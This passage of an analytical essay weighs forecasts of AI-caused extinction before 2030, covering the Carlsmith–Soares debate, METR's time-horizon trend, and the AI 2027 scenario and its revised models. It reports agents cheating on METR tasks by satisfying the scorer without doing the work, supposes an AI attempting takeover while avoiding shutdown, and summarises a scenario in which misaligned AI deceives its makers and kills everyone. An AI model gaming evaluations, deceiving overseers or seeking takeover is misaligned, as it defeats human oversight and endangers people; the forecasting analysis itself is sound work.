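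Soares put the three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. When he then went through all six quickly, he got 69%. The extra steps lowered his answer even though he was watching for that effect, but only by 8 points. The difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% must therefore come almost entirely from their beliefs about AI.

### Routes that the premises leave out

A list of premises also misses any disaster that happens without one of them. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, since the premises cover most of the ways he can imagine a catastrophe.

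Soares thinks the structure is the wrong way round. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that most possible futures end in ruin, and that avoiding it is the narrow target. In his comments on Carlsmith he sketches what an argument for survival might look like if it had to pass through stages too. Humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of surviving. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

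Carlsmith found this helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might be good enough to solve an easy problem. He thinks some claims are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all be true, and others are not, so one has to look at each claim. His example of a conjunctive claim is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Nobody should object to multiplying the probabilities there. He also points out that people who refuse to break a claim into parts can overlook how much it requires. Even the simplest case for AI doom requires both that the AI gets built and that everyone dies as a result.

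Multiplying probabilities across stages suits extinction before 2030 better than it suited Carlsmith's original question. The formula leaves out no routes to extinction, because the arrival years cover every case and the last term covers any route that doesn't need takeover-capable AI. The deadline itself requires AI to arrive in time and the lag after arrival to be short enough. The objection that extra steps artificially lower the estimate has more force within the conditional risk, where misalignment, a successful takeover and the resulting deaths could each become a separate stage. Assigning each a cautious 50% would give 12.5% without any thought about AI.

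Even if the conditional risk is very high, the chance of extinction before 2030 also depends on the chance of arrival and the lag. Soares's two later probabilities multiply to about 90%. They are for existential catastrophe, but if we treat them as probabilities of extinction and replace the 25% in the invented example with 90%, the chance of extinction before 2030 rises from 2.4% to about 8.6%. Soares would probably object to the lag figures, because the AI he fears could wipe out humanity "in an afternoon". If the lag were always short enough for extinction to happen before 2030, the same 40% chance of arrival would give 36%.

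## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters often start with a chart from the non-profit METR to estimate when dangerous AI could arrive. The chart plots each new model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Since 2019 that length has doubled every few months. Extending the trend to tasks that would take a person a year gives a rough date for very capable agents. The forecasting models behind *AI 2027* and its successors use the same data.

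### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

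An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt. Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. With *t* for the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have even odds of success on a 16-hour task, two to one on an eight-hour task, and four to one (80%) on a four-hour task.

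The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than the person. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling of the horizon takes up the same distance, and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time. The first five rows below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

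| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval, for the newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

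The intervals are so wide because METR had too few difficult tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so when a model solves many of the hardest tasks, there is little data to determine the upper end of its curve. METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

METR has since built a harder task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff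 found none of the designs clearly useful. Designing useful tests takes a skill close to the research taste that separates a superhuman AI researcher from an automated coder.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours. Seven doublings multiply a number by 128, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings short of a year. In general:

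Time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

The current time horizon depends on the success rate required. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, about nine doublings short of a year.

The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a long-run figure of about 210 days. Press coverage, including Newsroom America, often uses the round figure of four months. The table counts from mid-March 2026.

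| Doubling time | Basis | One-year horizon at 50% success | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024, newer tasks | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 109 days | METR, models since 2024, older tasks | April 2028 | November 2028 |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 196 days | METR, all models since 2019 | December 2029 | January 2031 |
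| 210 days | Greenblatt, long-run figure | March 2030 | May 2031 |

The two long-run doubling times differ by only two weeks, but that difference moves the 50% crossing from three weeks before the end of 2029 to eleven weeks after it. Extrapolating from recent models alone makes the date about two years earlier.

Neither window is clearly better. The long window includes more models, but it covers years before companies trained models to reason at length, which may have permanently changed the pace. The short window reflects current methods but includes so few models that each new release can shift the estimate. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR's fit to both years gave 89 days. The drop came partly from the new tasks and partly from newer models.

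Even the early dates in the table leave little time for extinction before 2030. Under the fast assumptions used earlier, an automated coder would have to arrive by about March 2028 and a superhuman AI researcher by about September 2028. If a one-year horizon at 50% success corresponds to an automated coder, only the 89-day trend is fast enough. The 109-day and four-month trends are also fast enough if that horizon corresponds to a superhuman AI researcher instead.

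But nobody knows whether a one-year horizon marks either of them. An automated coder isn't defined by a particular horizon. A one-month horizon might be enough if people split big projects into small pieces, and AI would reach it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months. If replacing people who know a company's code well took a ten-year horizon, the date at the same rate would be August 2029. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, long before anyone had measured a horizon of even a month, suggests some of the effects come early. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the chart implied little about AGI, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

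### How far to trust the starting point

The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that range alone shifts the crossing date by eleven months, from December 2027 to about November 2028. David Rein of METR warned that the measurements are "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

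The human times are uncertain as well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small sample, biased towards METR's own peers. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and also accounting for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

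The slope of the trend should be more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the slope stays the same. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 would change the date when the trend crosses a given length by about five months. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

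Cheating adds another source of error. Agents sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and reviewers then decide how to score them. Their decision can greatly change the estimated horizon. In an invented example, an agent makes 30 attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving 12 honestly, cheating on 9 and failing 9. With *b* equal to 1 and only these tasks included, the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure (a 40% success rate), 21 hours if the reviewers leave out the runs with cheating (57%), and 37 hours if cheating counts as success (70%).

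Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated may understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the run out assumes that the agent cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't, although an agent may well cheat because it is stuck. The instructions can also be at fault. Metavert describes cases where agents aimed for a stated score, as instructed, and lost marks for it.

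### Reliability and messy work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and points out that AI still has plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the forecast date but doesn't change the growth rate. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons are two doublings apart, or between six and fourteen months in the table.

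Requiring 99% success could shorten the horizon even further. If the curve with *b* equal to 1 still held at that level, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone can check its work. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the agent can try ten times and keep the attempt that succeeds. An agent choosing a research direction needs high reliability, because it may take months to find out that the choice was bad. So would an AI attempting a takeover, since a failed attempt could alert people who would then shut it down.

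METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they are self-contained and a program can score the result. Witkin adds, and METR acknowledges, that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

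The people METR times are also new to the task. An engineer who already knows the code can be much faster, perhaps ten times, and might finish what METR counts as a 16-hour task in under two hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated a 46% success rate in October on real research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam calculates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks.

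A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor stayed constant and the horizon doubled every four months, AI would reach a one-year horizon on real work at 80% success around November 2030 instead of March 2029. Even if the horizon doubled every 89 days, AI would not reach that level until August 2029. But AI could replace engineers before then, because few of them ever work on a year-long assignment without help.

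### Will the line bend?

All these dates assume a constant doubling time, which could shrink if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 50% horizon then reaches a year in December 2027 instead of July 2028, which is early enough to meet the March 2028 deadline for an automated coder.

METR's study of Anthropic gives this argument some support. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

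Naam replies that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and then a return to the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. However, those unreleased models all come from one company.

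The opposite argument is that progress will slow as companies run out of cheap ways to use more computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks recent gains came largely from letting models use much more computing power on each problem. Companies also greatly increased reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Both started as a small share of the budget, so a company could increase them tenfold without a tenfold increase in its total spending. Once they take up a large share, they can grow only as fast as the budget does, and progress should return to roughly its pre-2024 pace.

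A slowdown of this kind would have to start soon to matter much before 2030. If the doubling time were four months until the end of 2026 and seven months afterwards, the 50% horizon would reach a year in September 2029. If the change came a year later, the date would be December 2028. After about 2030, it would also cost trillions of dollars to keep expanding computing power at the recent rate. This cost may be a good reason to doubt forecasts for the 2030s, but it comes too late to rule out superhuman agents before 2030.

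One reply to Ord is that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a matching acceleration in total computing power. Companies evidently found better ways to use the computing power they had, and AI researchers might help them find more. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow that search.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. It also saw no sign of a slowdown. But AI was helping researchers much less then, so we can infer little from those data about how strong the feedback is now.

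### A second trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on software tasks than METR's horizon does. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the four-month figure, and would reach one year in May 2029.

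The index is only a partial check on METR's trend. It covers more kinds of work, but converting its scores into hours relies on METR's own data, and METR has almost no reliable data on tasks longer than 16 hours. Without the conversion, it is unclear what a score implies for extinction risk, because nobody knows what score an automated coder would need.

The two measures give different results for early 2026. METR's estimates rose steeply, with Opus 4.6 at twice the horizon of a model released two months earlier, but Marcus points out that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Later in the year Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he meant 50% success, that is about one doubling in the eight months after March, whereas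 a four-month doubling time would have given 64 hours. Progress may have slowed, or METR's noisy figure for Mythos Preview may have been too high.

Anthropic's unreleased models, however, suggest faster progress. If the whole frontier had advanced since March 2026 at 1.9 times Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, and continued to do so, the 80% horizon would reach one year in November 2027, a year and a half earlier than at the public pace.

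## The AI 2027 scenario and the models behind its dates

Forecasters who use METR's trend to date the arrival of an automated coder must decide what length of task the coder has to handle and whether the trend will speed up before then. The AI Futures Project has tried to answer both questions with simulation models. It built the early models to support *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, and has revised its dates at least five times since.

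*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI becomes better at coding than the company's best engineers in March 2027, takes over AI research by August, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going, and its misaligned AI kills everyone in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to make its AI safe, and power passes to a few dozen technology executives and US officials. They are too divided to run a harsh dictatorship, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario.

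Even in the race ending, extinction comes about six months after the deadline of 31 December 2029, although superintelligence arrives two years before it.

The AI 2027 team thought superhuman AI would probably arrive after 2027. Alexander told readers to treat the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Other team members expected it later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

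The story is based on two forecasts. The timelines forecast estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder. The takeoff forecast estimates how quickly more capable systems follow. It takes the time people would need to build each system without AI and divides it by the speedup that AI provides. If people alone would take four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and AI makes the work ten times as fast, the step takes about five months.

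The authors did not get their views from these models. They have said that they had formed those views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published the time-horizon trend that the simpler timeline model extends. The models are better evidence of whether the views are consistent than of how the authors reached them.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the arrival date of the superhuman coder with two simulations. Each draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

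One method extends METR's trend forward from March 2025, when the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumes that this horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Once the horizon is long enough, the method adds about four months for the coder to become fast and cheap enough. It then subtracts about a month because companies have better models in-house than they release. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own development a little.

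The two forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon the coder needs. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but that the coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tidier tasks. He gave an 80% chance to the range from one month to 1,200 years.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has also tested people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached the level of the best humans in 2026. In the simulation, Lifland used a much wider range for that date, from September 2025 to January 2031. An AI at that level would still be a long way from replacing engineers, so they listed what it would lack and guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own guesses.

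| Gap to close after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty agents per engineer, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
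| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, and their largest disagreement is over work without clear instructions or tests. In METR's newer results, models did worse on tasks that called for judgement, which suggests that this gap in ability is real but doesn't show how many months it will take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they had decent data only for time horizons and for cost and speed. Even there, Lifland's 80% interval for the 18-month gap at the top of the table was 2 to 144 months.

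Each forecaster then made a final forecast that allowed for things the models left out, such as geopolitics. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
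| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's own forecast was two or three years later than his models' output, because he distrusted the models. FutureSearch's forecast of 2033 was later still, but its interval begins in 2027, so its forecasters gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. That is much lower than Jurkovic's estimate, but still substantial for an event that could begin a takeoff.

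### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of both methods, based on the code as well as the write-up. His most serious objection was to the shape of the time-horizon curve.

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to growth that is faster than exponential. In those runs, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take:

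D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The part in brackets is always less than 1, so the total is less than 10*D*, however many doublings the coder needs. With *D* at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The starting horizon and the target make little difference to the date. The table leaves out the other adjustments and counts 2,000 hours of work as a year.

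| Horizon in March 2025 | Horizon needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 seconds | 10 years | July 2033 | August 2028 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | September 2044 | December 2028 |

In the last row, the AI of March 2025 can't do anything at all, but the accelerating curve still reaches a superhuman coder before 2029. The model's date therefore depends very little on METR's measurements of how capable AI is, and almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%.

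The simulation treated the 10% as exact, although nobody had measured it. At 5%, the ten-year horizon would arrive in June 2029 instead of April 2028. titotal also pointed out that several other curves fit METR's past data about as well and give very different forecasts.

AI 2027 did give an argument for acceleration. People seem to find it easier to progress from one-month projects to two-month projects than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. An AI that could plan, check and correct its own work might be able to continue for as long as a task required, so its time horizon would become infinite at some point. The faster doubling since 2024 also suggested acceleration. But this evidence supports only some acceleration at some time, while the model depended on a specific amount starting immediately.

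In their reply, the authors maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. They did not at first expect the critique to move their overall median much, but one of them later said that changes made in response to it might do so.

Lifland had already revised the models in May, after earlier feedback, and he apologised for not announcing the change. In a month, the time-horizon method's forecast had moved from 2027 to 2029, and the RE-Bench method's from 2028 to 2030. The 80% interval for the RE-Bench method now ended in 2095.

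titotal had also questioned how the models treated the help that AI gives before it can replace engineers, and this part turned out to contain a bug. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the authors meant the figure to be 1.87, but their code gave 3.06. Correcting it moved the median for the superhuman coder by about nine months, as Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025.

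### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Instead of drawing a curve through time horizons, it simulates the research process that makes AI better:

1. Human engineers and AI agents write code, and companies combine the code with computing power to run experiments.
2. Research taste determines how much the researchers learn from those experiments.
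3. What they learn makes training more efficient. Along with the growing supply of chips, this raises "effective compute", the amount of computing power that would have been needed to reach the same capability with older methods.
4. AI with more effective compute behind it codes better and has better research taste, so the next round goes faster.

The automated coder (AC), an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, which the group originally chose using METR's time horizons. After that, progress speeds up only if continued improvement in AI's research taste outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

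The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old ones did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to smaller speedups from AI before coding is fully automated. Faster coding speeds up only one part of the simulated research process.

The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which is not the main reason the group gave. Kokotajlo himself expected earlier dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted him as saying "around 2030" and reported his view that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

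### Back towards 2027

All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates forward.

| Revision | What changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's model medians for a superhuman coder: 2027 to 2029, and 2028 to 2030 | Feedback on the original models |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the old models | Smaller speedups from AI before coding is fully automatic |
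| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's AC median: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount | Evidence from the three months since the new model came out |
| August 2026 | AC medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Two new ways to date the AC, which roughly agreed with the old one |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic |

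By August the group no longer trusted time horizons as the way to forecast when coding will be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different dates. titotal had made much of this criticism a year earlier.

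They added a method based on the revenue of the leading AI company and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. Uplift is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

Time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. (In the full model the uplift grows faster as AI approaches full automation, which is part of the reason his final median was earlier.)

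The formula is much easier to argue with than an infinite horizon, because an uplift of 20 is easy to understand. Its weak point is the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, the formula gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

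The revenue method needs a similar judgement. Revenue at the leading company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the AI Futures Project projected revenue forward and guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached the automated coder milestone. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project conceded that they might have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

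The final forecasts in August differed much more than the results of the three methods. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Lifland had moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025, and because a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

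If the steps go as fast as assumed earlier, extinction before 2030 requires an automated coder by about March 2028. Kokotajlo's median was four months earlier than that, Halstead's was ten months later, and Lifland's was almost two years later.

The August forecasts also assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically possible. Earlier forecasts had not been clear about this, and the AI Futures Project found that its authors had made different assumptions. Some of the difference between the April and August forecasts may therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting.

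### The November forecast

By the group's estimate, METR's November report on Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

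- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much faster Anthropic's employees say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Comparing the growth in uplift with scores on the capabilities index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.
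- A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, provided that AI can keep accelerating by improving software alone.

They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI was providing a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because simulations with that starting point usually involve slower growth.

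February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler estimates. The date comes from the less than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations that weren't discarded. Unusual inputs produced those futures, which the model's makers had considered very unlikely. With a 4% prior, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely in a world with the large speedup as in one without it before the speedup became more likely than not. METR's own range for the total acceleration went down to 1.3. Unless the report is that strong, the forecasters moved so far because they had stopped trusting their model's 4%, and they then used the same model to get a date. They looked for the reason the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

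The simple estimates don't have this problem. Most of them leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, which would make the true dates earlier. But nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, some of it self-reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues warned that the employees' reports might be too bullish.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a separate objection about the step after the superhuman AI researcher, arguing that the group's model treats TED-AI as simply the next milestone of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence late accept that AI may soon automate AI research but think progress elsewhere will have to wait for data from other fields. METR studied research inside an AI company, so its report can't settle that disagreement. The objection matters directly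 for extinction risk, because an AI that could do nothing except AI research would have trouble taking over the world. It matters much less for the group's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also suspects that many people were correcting their earlier failure to take Anthropic and OpenAI at their word, and that they should have done so months before.

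### Grading the scenario

The group also compares *AI 2027* with actual events. If the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed, that speed gives another estimate of the date.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (listed by the AI Futures Project as February 2026), estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The leading company's revenue was about 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded the prediction. The speedup of AI research, which matters most for what happens next in the scenario, was at only 17%.

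In August they raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The two assessments aren't strictly comparable, because the second dropped some of the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

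The scenario was mostly right about the general direction of events. Its section for early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", which the authors reasonably considered apt. It also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and the actual gap was about seven. But the next section, "China Wakes Up", was largely wrong, since the Chinese government had not merged its AI projects into one. The authors also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that the scenario gives OpenBrain by mid-2026. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey question they had chosen.

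Then in November, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario moved ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues reported that a 1.7-fold speedup put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Naam reached the opposite conclusion that month, finding that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at 80% success, had grown far more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. Both could be right because they describe different quantities at different companies, so nobody can confidently derive a single pace of progress from comparisons with the scenario.

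Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are also limited evidence for the scenario's later predictions. So far, the scenario has mostly required AI to get better at coding and companies to earn and spend more money. From 2027 onwards, it requires AI to take over research, become superintelligent within months and deceive its makers.

### Responsiveness or instability?

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to have an earlier date in three months, they ought to adopt it now. We should therefore hope to see revisions in both directions, and a date that moved a year later every year would be much more worrying. If Mowshowitz's complaint is correct, some people's revisions in November were predictable.

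The size of the revisions can also show whether a forecaster overreacts to news. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in a probability, added up until the answer is known, should average p × (1 − p), where *p* is the starting probability. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2028, lowers it to 10%, and then raises it to 55%. The squared changes already total 0.21, above the expected average of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and the total will grow further before the answer is known. One overrun could result from a rare surprise, but a forecaster who regularly exceeded the average would be overreacting.

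Kokotajlo's dates have moved a long way relative to the uncertainty he stated. At the start of 2026 he gave about even odds that an automated coder would exist by late 2029. By August he gave a 90% chance that it would exist by April 2030, only a few months after that earlier date. Its authors felt somewhat more confident after the August update, but less than three months later they observed something that was almost impossible under their most bullish model. Lifland's much wider range left more room for such surprises.

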